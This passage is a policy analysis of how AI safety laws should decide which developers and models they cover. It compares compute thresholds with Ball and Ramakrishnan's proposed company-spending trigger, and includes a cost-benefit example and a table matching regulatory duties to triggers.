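Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the compute filter with one based on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that compute is becoming harder to define. A law has to specify, for example, whether to count work that a developer repeats after a training run crashes, or the large amount of compute used on a new technique that achieved nothing. Reinforcement learning and other later training used to take about 1% of a model's training compute, but by mid-2025 industry observers put the share at 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that OpenAI's o3-mini was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, though it matched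 the larger o1 in mathematics and programming. The list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than the list of leading models.

Their stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company may fail to protect a secret training method or to screen employees who could sabotage its systems. It may also have one model that works well independently but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately could miss what they can do together.

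A company could avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the FRONTIER Act would add up the revenue and spending of affiliates. Unlike the Act's top tier, their trigger would cover a research company with huge spending and no revenue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers. A spending threshold of $1 billion would miss a company that spends $350,000 making an open-weight model skilled at hacking. They admit that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier, and suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. In a note, they accept that a separate trigger for models with clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if legislators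 draft it cautiously. With that addition, their proposal would become an "either" rule that uses company spending instead of compute.

They also mention a compromise that would fix a gap in the FRONTIER Act, whose safety frameworks need to address only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A law could instead cover any company that has trained at least one such model and regulate all of that company's risky activities. The company would then also have duties for its smaller models, however capable they were.

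### Which duties suit which rule

The right rule depends on how a duty's burden compares with the harm it prevents. In the example with independent errors, switching from the filter to compute alone wrongly covers about 8 more harmless models for each additional dangerous model covered, and switching from compute alone to the "either" rule wrongly covers about 30 more.

Suppose a duty to report incidents costs $20,000 per model. Extending it from compute alone to the "either" rule costs about $5.7 million for cheap tests and $950,000 for applying the duty to the harmless models, or roughly $4.2 million for each extra dangerous model found. This is worthwhile if reporting reduces the chance of a $1 billion disaster from such a model by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If the duty cost $10 million per model, each extra dangerous model found would cost about $300 million, and the duty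 would have to reduce the chance of disaster by 30 percentage points.

Timing matters too, since some duties must start before anyone has a score.

| Duty | Suitable trigger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the regulator before training | Compute or company spending | The developer can estimate both in advance |
| Protecting the weights during training | Compute, as a rebuttable presumption | Protection can't wait for the final test but can end if the test shows it was unnecessary |
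| Testing for dangerous capabilities | A low compute threshold, company spending or a high score on a cheap test | The duty can't depend on the result of the thorough test it requires |
| Reporting serious incidents | Either compute or capability | The duty is cheap, so missing a dangerous model matters more than covering a harmless one |
| Regular assessment by outside specialists | Both compute and capability | Assessments are expensive and few people can do them well |
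| Costly safeguards against a particular danger | A high score on a test for that danger | The danger is the reason for the safeguards, however much compute the model took |

Company spending is also a good trigger for duties that concern the whole company, such as screening staff and protecting secret training methods.

For costly safeguards, compute should decide only which models must be tested. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats capability thresholds as a key trigger for additional safety measures and compute as an initial filter. If an outside researcher shows that a small model can help a novice make a pathogen, the developer should have to act even if the law never required it to test the model.
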